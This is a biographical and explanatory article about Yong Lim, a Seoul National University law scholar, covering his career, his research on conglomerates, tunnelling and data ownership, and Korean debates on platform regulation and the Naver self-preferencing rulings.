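# Yong Lim (임용): Career and Work in Competition Law and AI Policy

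## Education, legal practice and university posts

Yong Lim (임용) is a legal scholar at Seoul National University (SNU) who works mainly on competition law, which prohibits cartels, abuse of market power and mergers that harm competition. He also writes on information technology law, consumer protection and the governance of data and artificial intelligence. He practised at Kim & Chang, a large law firm in Seoul, before becoming an academic, and he holds a research doctorate from Harvard Law School. Since 2017 he has directed the SNU AI Policy Initiative, a research programme he co-founded.

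Searching for Yong Lim's Korean name, 임용, alongside the name of a university turns up hiring notices, because 임용 is also the ordinary Korean word for an appointment to a post. Searches can also turn up a different person, Daryl Lim, an American law professor with overlapping interests. Daryl Lim holds a chair at Penn State, works on intellectual property and competition policy, and has commented on South Korean AI law, as Penn State Dickinson Law's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim discusses South Korea’s new AI Basic Act* records.

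### Degrees and private practice

*Lim, Yong*, a profile on the website of Seoul National University's (SNU) graduate school of AI, gives the dates of Lim's education. He received an LL.B., a first degree in law, from SNU in 2008. He then went to Harvard for an LL.M., a one-year master's degree, in 2009–2010, and was enrolled there for the S.J.D. (Doctor of Juridical Science) from 2010 to 2017. His dissertation was on antitrust (competition law) and digitised personal information.

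The university credits the LL.B. to its School of Law, while Competition Policy International's short biography, *Yong Lim*, says he graduated from the College of Law. The biography is probably more exact, because Lim earned the degree before 2009, when South Korea opened graduate law schools, and law was then taught as an undergraduate subject. He joined the SNU faculty in 2015 and, going by these dates, was a professor for two years before he finished his doctorate.

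Competition Policy International says that Lim worked at Kim & Chang in Seoul before his academic career, but gives no years or practice area. The university's profile does not mention the firm, since its list of posts begins in 2015. He had therefore presumably left by then, but his starting date is unknown. It cannot be inferred from the year of his LL.B., because the national judicial examination of that period allowed candidates to qualify as lawyers before completing a law degree. Lim may have worked at the firm for some years before he left for Harvard in 2009, or he may equally have worked there during his doctorate. His later work suggests that he may have practised competition law there, but Kim & Chang handles most kinds of business law and no biography confirms it.

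Sangchul Park, another law professor, worked in technology, media and telecommunications at Kim & Chang in 2003–2009 and 2011–2016. Seoul National University lists him directly after Lim among the AI school's faculty, so these details are easily mistaken for Lim's.

### Posts at Seoul National University

Lim was an assistant professor at the SNU School of Law from 2015 to 2019 and became an associate professor in 2019. Undated biographies from the university, Competition Policy International and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for which he has served as an outside expert, all list him as an associate professor. Seoul National University School of Law's *Faculty Members* also lists full professors, and a promotion some years after 2019 would not be unusual. Associate professor is his last documented rank, but he may have been promoted by the end of 2026.

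Bong-Eui Lee, a full professor at the law school, also specialises in antitrust and economic regulation. Lim's listed fields lean more towards technology, which may be why the graduate school of AI lists him among its teachers of law and ethics. That group also includes Park and the philosopher Hyunseop Kim, who sat briefly as a judge in 2006 and whose main post is in the philosophy department. The AI school seems to have drawn the group from people with main posts elsewhere in the university, and Lim's entry is consistent with this because it lists professorships only at the law school. It is unclear whether he also holds a formal joint appointment, and none of the biographies lists the courses he teaches.

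Lim has also held two offices in the Korea Competition Law Association, the country's scholarly society for competition law. He was probably director of international affairs in 2015–2019 and executive director in 2019–2021. The university's profile lists the two periods and then the two titles, so these dates assume that both are in the same order. The rest of the list supports this reading, since it runs roughly from the latest post to the earliest, and so does the usual course of such careers, in which the broader office comes second.

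The terms of the association's presidents partly support this assignment of titles. Korea University records that its law professor Hwang Lee was president in 2019–2021, exactly the shorter of Lim's two periods. Dae-sik Hong of Sogang University was president by June 2021, when he listed the post in a paper on digital platforms. These dates fit well with an executive director who took office and left with Lee. However, the match proves only that 2019–2021 was one president's term, so the assignment of titles is likely but unconfirmed.

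### The law Lim works on, and the business groups

South Korea's main competition statute is the Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act (MRFTA), which dates from 1980. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) enforces it, along with much of the country's consumer law. Shin (2004), in *報告２ 韓国公正取引委員会における審決構造と手続についての改善法案*, a paper on reforming the commission's procedures, described it as both an administrative agency and a quasi-judicial body. The commission itself investigates suspected violations, interprets the statute, decides whether a company broke it and orders violators to stop. A company that disagrees can then go to court. Shin cautioned that the commission's expertise does not make its decisions always right.

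The commissioners themselves decide cases, either in full session or, for many cases, in panels of three. There have been nine commissioners, including the chair and vice-chair, but on 23 April 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment raising the number to eleven, the first increase in 30 years, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *공정위, 위원 정수 증원 및 디지털포렌식 조직 신설 등 조직 개편* (2026). The KFTC cited a growing caseload and the greater difficulty of cases in a digital economy. Shin & Kim expect the main effect to be in the three-member panels, where cases had piled up.

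The MRFTA covers more than a reader used to American or European competition law might expect, though its monopoly rules are familiar. In his paper on digital platforms, *디지털 플랫폼에 대한 독과점규제와 자율규제에 대한 시사점*, Hong (2021) describes those rules as requiring an analysis of a firm's market power and the state of competition in that market. He distinguishes them from rules on fair dealing, which concern how one business treats another. The best-known fair dealing rule forbids abuse of a superior bargaining position. A company can break it without dominating any market if it exploits a trading partner's dependence on it. Lim explained the rule to a foreign audience in Competition Policy International's *KOREA CHAPTER SUMMARY BOOKLET* (2021). He traced its inspiration to Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair methods of competition, and stressed that the Korean authorities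 enforce their version strictly, with administrative fines and possible criminal penalties.

Narrower statutes cover particular trades alongside the MRFTA. *온라인 플랫폼 중개거래의 공정화에 관한 제정법률안* (2020), a bill on online platforms from the KFTC (공정거래위원회), calls the MRFTA the general law on fair trade and discusses it alongside a special act for large retailers. That act covers businesses that sell in their own name, so it excludes platforms that only connect buyers with sellers.

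The commission's staff appointments give a fair idea of the range of its work. On 30 September, 주 (2026), in *[인사] 공정거래위원회* reported the appointment of heads for the divisions that handle standard contract terms and cartels in construction and energy, a team leader for construction subcontracting, and a new director for the bureau that monitors business groups.

That bureau exists because of South Korea's chaebol, large business groups controlled by a family, usually the founder's. Samsung, Hyundai and LG are the best known abroad. People usually justify competition law by pointing to markets and consumers. An opinion column in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, 전자신문's *[ET시론]실효적인 공정거래법 집행, 민생경제 회복의 밑거름* (2026), repeats the common comparison of competition law to a Magna Carta for the market economy and treats the consumer as the market's sovereign. That reasoning alone would not lead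 an authority to ask who owns whom across forty unrelated companies. The question arises in South Korea because a chaebol consists of many legally separate companies, often in unrelated industries, and the family can direct all of them while owning rather little.

As a simplified example, suppose a family owns 30% of company A, A owns 30% of company B, and B owns 30% of company C, and the remaining shares are so scattered that 30% is enough for control. The family then controls C, but its claim on C's profits is only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Suppose the family also owns all of a small supplier, D, and has C overpay D by 100 million won. The family gains 100 million won through D and loses only 2.7 million through C. The other shareholders of A, B and C bear the remaining 97.3 million of C's loss.

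The wrong described so far is against shareholders, and there is a respectable argument that company law should deal with it, not a competition authority. The counterargument is that it also harms the independent supplier who offered C a better price and lost the order. This supplier has no claim as a shareholder because it owns no shares in C. If enough group companies buy from D for reasons unrelated to price or quality, efficient rivals leave D's market and new ones do not enter. Cheap loans and guarantees inside a group can do similar damage by keeping a weak affiliate alive and harming stronger outsiders.

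An authority that looks at one market at a time may notice late or not at all. The MRFTA presumes that a firm is dominant when it has half of a market, or when it is among up to three firms that together have three quarters, but D may have only a tenth. The group as a whole may hold a modest share in each of thirty markets and still have more weight in the economy than any single share shows. In 1986, Korean legislators responded by adding rules on the groups themselves, including limits on affiliates of a large group holding each other's shares. The KFTC now designates the large groups every year by the size of their assets. Designated groups must disclose information and face restrictions on how their affiliates deal with one another.

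How strictly to enforce these rules is a political question as well as a legal one. Affiliates often have good reasons to trade with each other, such as securing supply or protecting technical secrets, and a rule that treats every internal sale as suspect would raise costs without any benefit. According to Shin & Kim's *2022. 8. 공정위 업무보고와 시사점* (2022), the KFTC's August 2022 programme promised the president closer monitoring of unfair support between affiliates and of private gain by those in control, but also a large-group system run in a way that put less burden on business.

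### Government service

SNU professors sometimes move to the KFTC. Kijeong Han, dean of the law school from 2020 to 2022, became its chair in September 2022, according to the OECD's *Kijeong Han*. MLex's *Seoul National University economics professor Ju Biung-ghi nominated as KFTC chairman* (2025) reported that the presidential office chose another SNU professor, the economist Ju Biung-ghi, for the post in August 2025. Others advise from outside the commission, such as Hwang Lee, the former president of the competition law association, who chaired a division of the council that advises South Korea's president on the economy.

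No biography of Lim lists a comparable office. The closest is OECD's *Yong Lim*, which says he "contributed to government policy in digital competition and governance" as director of the SNU AI Policy Initiative. This could mean anything from a commissioned study to a seat on an advisory committee. Academics rarely leave a government title out of their biographies, so he has probably not held a senior one, though his biographies could easily have left out a short advisory appointment.

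## Scholarship on conglomerates, data and corporate control

Much of Lim's research concerns firms that operate in many markets at once, including large technology companies and South Korea's business groups. Competition authorities usually define a market and then assess a firm's power in it, a method that works badly for such firms. Lim has also written about who should control personal data.

### The old case against conglomerates

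In *Tech Wars: Return of the Conglomerate* (Journal of Korean Law, February 2020), Lim considers whether large technology groups justify reviving an American suspicion of conglomerates, companies or groups that run many different, often unrelated, businesses. American authorities and courts acted on that suspicion mostly in the 1960s. Lim reviews their theories of harm and why antitrust law abandoned them.

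One theory, predation by cross-subsidy, was that a conglomerate could use profits from one business to sell below cost in another until its rivals there closed. Economists objected that profits elsewhere do not make the losses smaller. If a group loses $100 million by selling below cost, it gains only if it can later raise prices enough to earn back more than that before new rivals arrive. A single-product firm with good credit faces the same calculation. The US Supreme Court took this view in its 1993 Brooke Group decision, and a plaintiff now must show both prices below cost and a realistic prospect that the predator will recover its losses.

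Entrenchment was the fear that a rich parent company would make a leading firm too strong to challenge. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that Procter & Gamble could not keep Clorox, which sold almost half of America's household bleach, partly because Procter & Gamble's advertising discounts might discourage smaller bleach makers from competing. Because cheaper advertising is a saving, critics complained that the court had treated efficiency as a reason to forbid a merger.

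Reciprocal dealing means buying from those who buy from you. Consolidated Foods, a large buyer of processed food, acquired a maker of dried onion and garlic, and some of its suppliers then felt pressure to buy their garlic from that maker. The Supreme Court ruled against the merger in 1965. Critics later objected that a buyer with real power over its suppliers can demand a lower price, and gains little by making them buy garlic they do not want. By the early 1980s the American agencies had largely stopped challenging mergers on any of these grounds.

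### Why technology groups diversify

Lim argues that technology groups diversify for other reasons. The first is fear of displacement. A search engine or social network may lose its position to a different kind of product that makes it unnecessary, rather than to a better version of itself. Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012, when people were moving to phones and to sharing photographs, is a familiar example. Groups also diversify to engage their customers more widely. A group that sells a phone, a music service and a payment app reaches the same person many times a day and can use each service to introduce another.

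Lim's remaining reason is that data can become more valuable when a company combines them across services. In his example, Google has a wine lover's searches but no data about restaurants, so it misjudges what the person wants. A search alone is weak evidence of that. Someone who looks up a Burgundy producer may want to buy a bottle, find a restaurant that serves it, or settle an argument. Records of where the person books tables and what they order would help distinguish these cases.

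The claim is that the searches and the restaurant records are worth more to Google together than the sum of their separate values. Google might then sensibly enter the restaurant business, or buy a company in it, even if that business would earn little by itself.

The data argument explains why Google would want a reservation company's records better than it explains why Google would want to own the company. Google could pay for the records instead, but that may not work. The two companies would find it hard to agree on a price before Google knew what the records added, and privacy law may restrict sharing data between companies more than using it within one. How far the argument explains conglomerates therefore depends partly on how easily companies can buy and sell data.

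Bohyeong Kim offers a rival explanation based on finance, attributing the Korean internet company Kakao's spread into many businesses to corporate strategy rather than technology. Kakao bought start-ups and competitors, turned in-house projects into subsidiaries, and put more weight on raising its valuation than on profit. Kim also sees similarities between Kakao and the chaebol. This investor-driven expansion seems closer to that of the American conglomerates of the 1960s, many of which paid for acquisitions with highly priced shares, than to the expansion Lim describes. A company can have both motives, but a group that mainly wants combined data can be expected to connect its services closely, while one that mainly wants a high valuation may be content to list them separately on the stock exchange.

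### Restraint and rivalry between the giants

Technology groups that expand in this way often compete with each other in several markets. Economists call this multi-contact competition, and since the 1950s some have worried that it makes firms compete less aggressively, because a firm that attacks a rival in one market invites retaliation in all the others.

Suppose two firms are keeping prices high in two markets. In the first, a price cut would gain either firm 30 at once and cost it 20 in later profits, so each has reason to cut. In the second, a price cut would gain 10 and cost 25, so neither does. Now suppose each firm responds to a price cut in one market by cutting prices in both. A firm that cuts its price in one market may as well do so in both, which would gain it 40 and cost it 45. Both firms are then better off keeping prices high, even in the first market. Douglas Bernheim and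 Michael Whinston showed in 1990 that this effect depends on differences between the markets or the firms. If everything is identical, linking the markets only doubles both the gain and the loss from cutting prices.

Lim concludes that stable mutual restraint among the technology giants is unlikely, and his account of their motives supports this conclusion. A firm that fears displacement cannot safely leave a neighbouring market to a rival, because the product that replaces its own may come from there. The later profits that restraint protects (the 45 in the example) are also worth less to a firm that may not survive to collect them.

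He acknowledged that he knew of no quantitative evidence of such restraint, but a lack of studies does not show that the giants compete hard either. Studies of other industries have found the effect. William Evans and Ioannis Kessides reported in 1994 that American airlines charged higher fares on routes where the competing carriers also met on many other routes. However, airlines sell much the same product everywhere and can see each other's prices, which makes restraint easier to maintain than it would be between a search engine and an online shop.

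In Lim's view, the giants compete to reach and engage customers, whatever the product. He calls this rivalry "access competition." A video service and a shopping site can be rivals in this sense even though nobody would substitute one for the other. An authority that examines one market at a time can overlook this rivalry. Lim's example is the American review of Google's purchase of DoubleClick, whose software placed advertisements on other companies' websites.

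The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, cleared that deal in December 2007 by four votes to one, reasoning that Google and DoubleClick did not compete in the same market. It also considered whether the combined records would shut out rivals, and found that neither company's data were essential for competing in online advertising. The deal looks more important in terms of access to people, because Google could already reach them while they searched, and DoubleClick would help it reach them across much of the rest of the web.

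Later events partly support Lim. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for the tools that publishers use to sell advertising space and for the exchanges where they sell it. One of the products at issue descended from DoubleClick's. But ordinary market analysis can describe the harm in both markets, so the 2007 clearance may have been a different kind of mistake from the one Lim describes.

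### The structural critics and the later rulings

Lim cites Lina Khan, a legal scholar who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025. She is the best-known of the structural critics, who think antitrust law should focus on how an industry is organised and who depends on whom, rather than mainly on prices. In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), Khan also argued that examining one market at a time misses how a company uses its position in several. Her evidence included Amazon's treatment of Quidsi, an online seller of nappies. Amazon cut its prices so far that Quidsi's managers estimated Amazon would lose $100 million on nappies in three months, and Quidsi sold itself to Amazon in 2010.

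That is close to the cross-subsidy theory that the courts had abandoned, and it suggests a weakness in arguing from rivalry among the giants. Amazon may compete fiercely with Google for access to shoppers and still drive out a nappy seller that has no other business, so even convincing evidence of competition for access would not refute Khan's argument. American policy also moved towards the structural critics after Lim wrote. The merger guidelines of December 2023 again treated mergers that entrench or extend a dominant position as potentially illegal.

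Google's payments to Apple are a harder test of Lim's doubts about mutual restraint, though he could not have made this comparison in 2020. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser. In August 2024, Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, partly through such agreements. He found that the prospect of losing this money discouraged Apple from launching its own search engine.

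Apple did stay out of Google's main market, search, for years, but it did so under a contract. The theory of multi-contact competition predicts restraint that firms maintain only because they fear retaliation. If Apple had been afraid to enter search, Google would not have needed to pay it so much. The two companies also kept competing in phones, maps and online storage. The case does not refute Lim's prediction about tacit restraint, but it shows that the prediction covers less than it seems to, because large firms can pay rivals to stay out of their markets when fear of retaliation is not enough.

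The same ruling was largely about access. The agreements covered default settings that carried around half of American search queries, and Mehta treated control of those settings as how Google kept rivals out. He had first defined an ordinary market for general search, which again suggests that the conventional method can deal with access when one firm plainly dominates one market. In September 2025 he barred exclusive agreements and ordered Google to share some search data, but let it keep paying for placement. He gave weight to the new threat that AI chatbots posed to search, which fits Lim's point about displacement.

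Lim warned that access is hard to measure. A November 2025 ruling shows one way to measure it. The FTC had accused Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of monopolising social networking among friends and family. Judge James Boasberg looked at how people spend their time, including what they did when an app was unavailable, and found that they moved to TikTok and YouTube. He counted those services as competitors, and Meta won. The risk is that if rivalry for attention broadens the market, each firm's share shrinks, and the idea of access competition may help the companies it was meant to draw attention to.

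More competition for access to data may not be good for users either. Ormerod warns in *Disciplining Mechanisms* that competitive pressure can lead firms to exploit personal data, and that privacy rules tend to favour the largest firms. In Lim's example, several companies competing to understand the wine lover would all want the restaurant records.

### Tunnelling in Korean business groups

When a family has a group company overpay a supplier that the family owns, it is tunnelling. The word describes controlling shareholders who move value out of a company at the expense of its other owners. Cho and Lim (2018), in *Tunneling by Related‐party Transactions*, trace it to a paper by Johnson and colleagues from 2000. (This is a different Lim, who worked at a research institute of the CJ group.)

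*Competition and Corporate Governance* (2016), which Yong Lim wrote with Geeyoung Min, examines whether tunnelling concerns only the other shareholders. A version was online by July 2015, when Lim and Min gave their affiliations as Harvard and Columbia. The published article compares the United States, which has traditionally left tunnelling to corporate law, with South Korea, which also uses competition law. South Korean legislators added the Undue Support Clause to the MRFTA in 1996 to stop companies from propping up others with money, assets or staff on unusually favourable terms.

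Lim and Min propose that the two bodies of law work together. They argue that the United States and other countries tend to overlook the harm that tunnelling does outside the firm, and that Korea's experience gives them reason to reconsider. Using both bodies of law also has a practical advantage, because a competition authority can investigate without waiting for shareholders to act. Shareholders of the company that loses money may sue, but those of the company that receives it have no reason to complain.

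The harm that the authority should have to prove is harder to define. The usual answer, which resembles the old American entrenchment theory, is that support from the group lets an affiliate keep a position it would otherwise lose. Lim and Min criticise this theory. One difficulty is that much tunnelling enriches a family without changing any market, since the recipient may be small or not a business at all. Another is that a parent's money can help a weak entrant challenge a strong incumbent, which is good for competition.

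The Korean courts met the first difficulty in a case about Samsung SDS, an information technology company in the Samsung group. The company had sold bonds carrying rights to buy its shares to members of the controlling family at a low price. The KFTC imposed a fine, but in 2004 the Supreme Court ruled against the commission because the commission had not shown how a transfer of wealth to individuals harmed fair trade in a market. In 2013 legislators added a separate rule against giving improper benefits to the controlling family. In a 2022 case about Korean Air, the Supreme Court held that the KFTC must still prove that a benefit is improper, judged by whether it may maintain or deepen the concentration of economic power. For part of the problem, Korean law has thus moved away from harm to a particular market, and so from entrenchment theory.

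Whether this still counts as competition law is debatable. Myungsu Hong observes in *Korea's Chaebol Regulations and the Relationship between Competition and Company Law* that competition law has to some extent replaced company law in regulating the chaebol, and that most OECD countries have no similar rules. According to an OECD paper on the Korean system, the MRFTA addresses the underlying gap between control and ownership by forbidding circular shareholdings and regulating holding companies, and addresses the consequence of that gap by banning tunnelling.

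Company law can do a good deal on its own to restrain controlling shareholders. *How Corporate Governance Affects Firm Value* examines a 1999 Korean reform that made boards more independent at firms with assets above 2 trillion won, comparing firms just above and just below that threshold. Share prices rose strongly at large firms whose controllers had an incentive to tunnel, which suggests that investors expected the new boards to prevent some of it. In 2025 South Korea also extended directors' duty of loyalty from the company to its shareholders. This weakens the argument that a competition authority has to intervene because company law is ineffective. It does not affect Lim and Min's main point, because share prices measure gains to investors rather than losses to outside suppliers.

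### Personal data: ownership, portability and privacy

Lim's 2017 Harvard dissertation is titled *The Rules of the Game in a New World*, according to Competition Policy International. Its subtitle presents digitised personal information as a new frontier for antitrust. Public descriptions give little more, so its argument is uncertain. The subject was unsettled while Lim was writing. Many digital services are free to users, so authorities have no price to study. Some lawyers proposed treating personal data as the price. Others treated privacy as an aspect of product quality that a dominant firm might let decline, or data as an input that rivals need. Lim used the idea of data as an input in *Tech Wars*, where combined data give a firm a reason to expand.

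His main Korean book in the area is *Data Ownership* (데이터 오너십, Pakyoungsa, Seoul, 2019), which he published with Haksoo Ko, an SNU law professor who later chaired South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. Some English reference lists give his name as "Y. Im", another romanisation of 임, so a search for "Lim" will miss them.

The book came out during a political debate about whether people can own data. The Korean Civil Act recognises ownership of "things", meaning physical objects, electricity and other natural forces that people can control. In November 2019 the lawmaker Kim Se-yeon proposed adding data to that definition to secure individuals' ownership and encourage trade, according to the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. The usual objection is that data differ from things because many people can use the same record at once, and one record often concerns several people. For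 example, a restaurant bill may describe the diner, the restaurant and the waiter, and it is not obvious which of them should own the data.

Lim's colleague Sangchul Park had suggested a looser meaning of data ownership. In *Reforming Data Protection Law* (2018), ownership is a person's ability to put data on the market in return for something of value, such as a free service, and to take the data back by returning that value. Someone who had accepted a discount for sharing a shopping history could repay it and withdraw the history. This avoids some of the problems with property law, but it would be difficult to apply once a company had used the data to draw conclusions or train a system.

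Data portability is a person's right to have their data moved from one company to another, regardless of who owns the data. The OECD lists it among the subjects of Lim's publications, together with data ownership and privacy, but gives no titles. South Korea introduced such a right for financial data in 2020 and has since extended it to other fields. Portability can help competition by letting customers leave a dominant service without losing years of records, but it can also harm competition by letting them send their data to a dominant company such as Google. The European Union's Data Act addresses this by barring the largest platforms from receiving data under its portability rules for connected devices.

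Lim has also written about cases in which individuals' control over their data has to be limited. *Data Governance and Trust* (Park, Lim and Ko, 2022), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, draws lessons from South Korea's handling of COVID-19. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, the country had given health authorities the power to collect patients' phone locations and card payments without consent. In early 2020, officials published the movements of infected people in such detail that neighbours could sometimes identify them. The authorities then published less, while contact tracers kept their access to the underlying records.

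## Public positions on platform regulation and competition in AI

Lim has spoken publicly about whether large online platforms need separate rules and how competition authorities should approach artificial intelligence. The best records of his views are the organisers' summaries of a July 2021 panel and a June 2024 OECD hearing, which paraphrase most of what he said.

### The 2021 panel on platforms

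Competition Policy International's *Regulating Online Platforms* (2021) summarises a discussion between four professors and a Japanese lawyer about how South Korea should approach online platforms. The KFTC had published a draft platform law on 28 September 2020, and the bill reached the National Assembly on 28 January 2021, according to Hong, a panellist. The summary misdates the proposal to September 2021, two months after the panel met. The bill would have required platforms to give business users copies of contracts, listed specific abuses of a superior bargaining position and raised penalties.

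Lim reviewed the KFTC's recent cases. In October 2020 the commission had fined Naver, which runs the country's leading search engine, for self-preferencing, which means favouring a platform's own products or services over those of others that depend on it. The commission had allowed Delivery Hero, a German food delivery company, to buy its Korean rival Woowa Brothers only if Delivery Hero sold its existing Korean business. Apple had settled a case about the terms it imposed on mobile carriers in February 2021, under a three-year consent decree.

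The commission had also applied the rule on superior bargaining position to Delivery Hero's Korean arm, which had stopped restaurants from charging less on competing apps. So existing law already covered mergers, favouritism and harsh contract terms. This could be an argument against a new statute, but the summary does not attribute that argument to Lim.

In his only quoted remarks on what to do next, Lim called for a lot of experimentation and, for the time being, "a more complementary way where you have both self-regulation and regulation coming together". According to the organiser's paraphrase, he also warned against targeting only certain companies, because rules for big technology firms could affect innovation and competition more widely. He wanted regulators to consider the burden on smaller firms and to learn from other countries' models.

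In the paraphrase, Lim proposes that platforms notify the regulator before changing an algorithm in ways that affect important parameters. Lim added that this could be tedious, and cited two precedents. A European Union regulation requires platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings, and Microsoft's American antitrust settlement required it to disclose technical interfaces to other software makers. Naver's case illustrates the difficulty, since the company changed its shopping algorithm dozens of times during the period the KFTC examined.

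Dae-sik Hong went further than Lim. He thought existing Korean law was adequate and saw little empirical evidence that platforms were prone to abuse their bargaining power. He also pointed out that the communications regulator already had authority over platforms under telecommunications law, so a new statute could leave two agencies competing to regulate the same conduct. He thought strict rules would help established platforms and hurt start-ups. Lim shared the concern about small firms but did not rule out new regulation.

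The KFTC's argument rests more on how these markets develop. PYMNTS's *South Korea’s Antitrust Chief Backs Stronger Rules for Digital Platforms* (2025) quotes KFTC chair Ju Biung-ghi as saying that network effects eventually leave a few platforms dominating the world market. A network effect makes a service more useful as more people join it, so a small lead can grow by itself. If Ju is right, rivals may be gone before anyone can prove abuse. Hwang Lee, the former president of the competition law association, reports the opposing view that Korean markets remain highly competitive. That view cites the quick entry of Chinese shopping platforms and Google's share of search, which approached 40% in 2024.

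### The Naver rulings and the fairness of algorithms

Jenny Lee reported in *Naver secures top-court reversal on South Korea self-preferencing ruling* (2025) that the fine Lim described in 2021 was 26.6 billion won, or about $18.7 million. The fine concerned Naver Shopping, which compares products from many online shops. Naver also runs Smart Store, a marketplace for independent sellers. The KFTC found that Naver had adjusted Naver Shopping's algorithm so that products from Smart Store appeared higher than those from competing marketplaces.

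The Seoul High Court upheld the decision in December 2022. It relied on internal documents as evidence of intent, and on Smart Store's faster growth in sales, sellers and market share as evidence of harm. On 16 October 2025 the Supreme Court (대법원) reversed that judgment in *2023두32709 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025). It held that no law requires a platform to treat rivals' services as favourably as its own merely because it is dominant. The KFTC had to prove both an intention to restrict competition and a concrete risk that the conduct would do so.

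On the risk, the judges noted that competing marketplaces made a relatively small share of their sales through Naver Shopping, because most of their customers came to them directly. If a marketplace made 10% of its sales through Naver Shopping, for example, losing a fifth of those would reduce its total sales by 2%. The rivals' sales had kept growing, and strong newcomers had entered the market. The High Court should therefore have asked whether Smart Store grew because of the algorithm, because sellers and shoppers preferred it, or because online shopping was growing anyway.

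The Supreme Court was equally doubtful about Naver's intent. The KFTC had picked five adjustments that favoured Naver from among dozens. The court reasoned that an algorithm improves by trial and error, and that some changes will happen to help its owner. The KFTC had also accused Naver of deceiving shoppers, but Naver had explained the factors behind its default ranking and let people sort by price, date or number of reviews instead.

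Self-preferencing can still be unlawful under the ruling. A platform would have a much weaker defense if it sent its rivals most of their customers and those rivals shrank after it changed its ranking. But the KFTC will find it hard to separate the effect of one adjustment from other changes in a growing market. The court sent the case back to the High Court, so the reversal did not itself cancel the fine. The outcome of the new hearing is unconfirmed.

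The KFTC lost a second case on 6 November, *2023두38219 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025), about Naver's video search. It had accused Naver of giving its own video service better information about the algorithm and extra weight in the results. The High Court had upheld only the complaint about extra weight, and the Supreme Court rejected that too, according to Digital Today.

Reactions were divided. *Korea's NAVER Shopping*, from the American research centre ICLE, called the first ruling a rightful correction of a hasty attempt to copy the European Union's case against Google Shopping. Lee and Lee reported in *South Korean lawmakers rally behind platform bills after Supreme Court's Naver ruling* (2025) that the KFTC and ruling-party lawmakers complained that the court had severely weakened enforcement against manipulated algorithms.

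Lim's position on the rulings is undocumented. He has two indirect connections to Naver. The company has worked with the SNU AI Policy Initiative, and Kim & Chang, where Lim once practised, represented it in the shopping appeal, according to the firm's own *Naver Shopping Prevails in Supreme Court Appeal Regarding Alleged Search Algorithm Self-Preferencing*. Lim joined SNU ten years before that ruling, and nothing suggests that he took part in the case.

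He did give a paper on a closely related subject while the appeal was pending. On 21 June 2024 he presented "Fairness of Algorithms: From the Perspective of the Fair Trade Act" (the MRFTA) at a conference of the KFTC and the Korea Competition Law Association, according to Asia Business Daily's *Han Ki-jung "Concerns Raised from the Perspective of Manipulated AI Algorithm Competition*. Managers from Naver and Meta and a KFTC director joined the discussion of the session's papers.

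No text of the paper was found, so its argument is unknown. The title could refer to several questions, because the MRFTA contains more than one concept of fairness. In the Naver case, for example, the KFTC argued that the same ranking changes abused Naver's dominance, unfairly discriminated between trading partners and deceived customers. A ranking can mislead shoppers without hurting any rival marketplace, and it can hurt a rival even when the way it works is fully disclosed.

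The commission has since begun collecting its own evidence on how rankings affect shoppers. In June 2026 it published its first consumer experiment on algorithmic self-preferencing, according to the law firm BKL's *KFTC Publishes Study on Algorithmic Self-Preferencing* (2026).

### The platform bills in late 2026

Parliament never passed the 2020 bill. The conservative government that took office in 2022 preferred self-regulation, until a fire at a Kakao data centre that October turned opinion against dominant platforms. The KFTC then planned to designate the largest platforms in advance and ban them from certain practices, as the European Union's Digital Markets Act does. It dropped that plan in September 2024 and proposed amending the MRFTA instead.

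According to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2024*, the amendment would presume dominance for a platform with at least 60% of its market and 10 million users, or for the top two or three platforms with a combined 85% and 20 million users each. Platforms presumed dominant could not favour their own services, tie products together, stop users from using competing platforms, or demand terms as good as those offered elsewhere, unless they could justify the conduct. Hwang Lee puts Naver's share of search at 52.7% at the end of 2023, so it would have fallen below the first threshold but probably met the second together with Google.

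A presumption of this kind would shift much of the burden of proof that the KFTC failed to meet in the Naver case. President Lee Jae-myung promised a platform law before taking office in June 2025, but American opposition has made passing one risky. The US trade representative had said the Korean proposals discriminated against American companies, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries that regulate American platforms.

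*South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026), a Washington think tank report supporting the American complaint, found that the KFTC's average fine on American firms in 2016–2025 was 21 times its average fine on Korean firms, or three times excluding abuse-of-dominance cases. This gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because fines under the MRFTA depend partly on the sales affected, and the American companies that face cases in South Korea tend to be very large.

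By November 2026 the government and the ruling Democratic Party had turned to the less prominent Win-Win Cooperation Act, which deals with relations between large and small businesses. Electronic Times interpreted this as a way round the trade dispute. The lawmaker Song Jae-bong had introduced an amendment to the act in August. The same newspaper had reported that the amendment would let the Ministry of SMEs and Startups investigate platforms' fees and payment periods, decide whether their conduct was unfair and act on it.

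Platform companies called the proposed amendment to the Win-Win Cooperation Act (상생협력법) a second platform act. At a National Assembly event on 3 December, critics warned of double regulation, according to 이데일리's *“제2의 온플법 될라”…상생협력법 개정안에 이중규제 등 우려↑* (2026). Academics also argued that a cap on fees could raise small merchants' costs and that compulsory disclosure could expose trade secrets, ZDNet Korea reported. The amendment was still under discussion in early December.

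Hong raised the same objection about overlapping agencies in 2021, though the second agency was then a different ministry. Lim's remarks that year are too general to show whether he would support this amendment, which combines cooperation with regulation but also singles out one kind of company.

### Competition in AI

The OECD's agenda, *Conference on Generative AI and Competition Policy* (2024), lists Lim as presenter and moderator of a session on data in AI models at a conference in Seoul on 27 May 2024, which the KFTC co-hosted. The agenda does not describe his argument. A few weeks later, he addressed the wider subject as one of two invited experts at a hearing of the OECD's Competition Committee. The OECD's *Summary of the Hearing on Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2025) dates the hearing to 13 June 2024, but Lim's slides are dated 12 June, the first day of the committee's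 three-day meeting.

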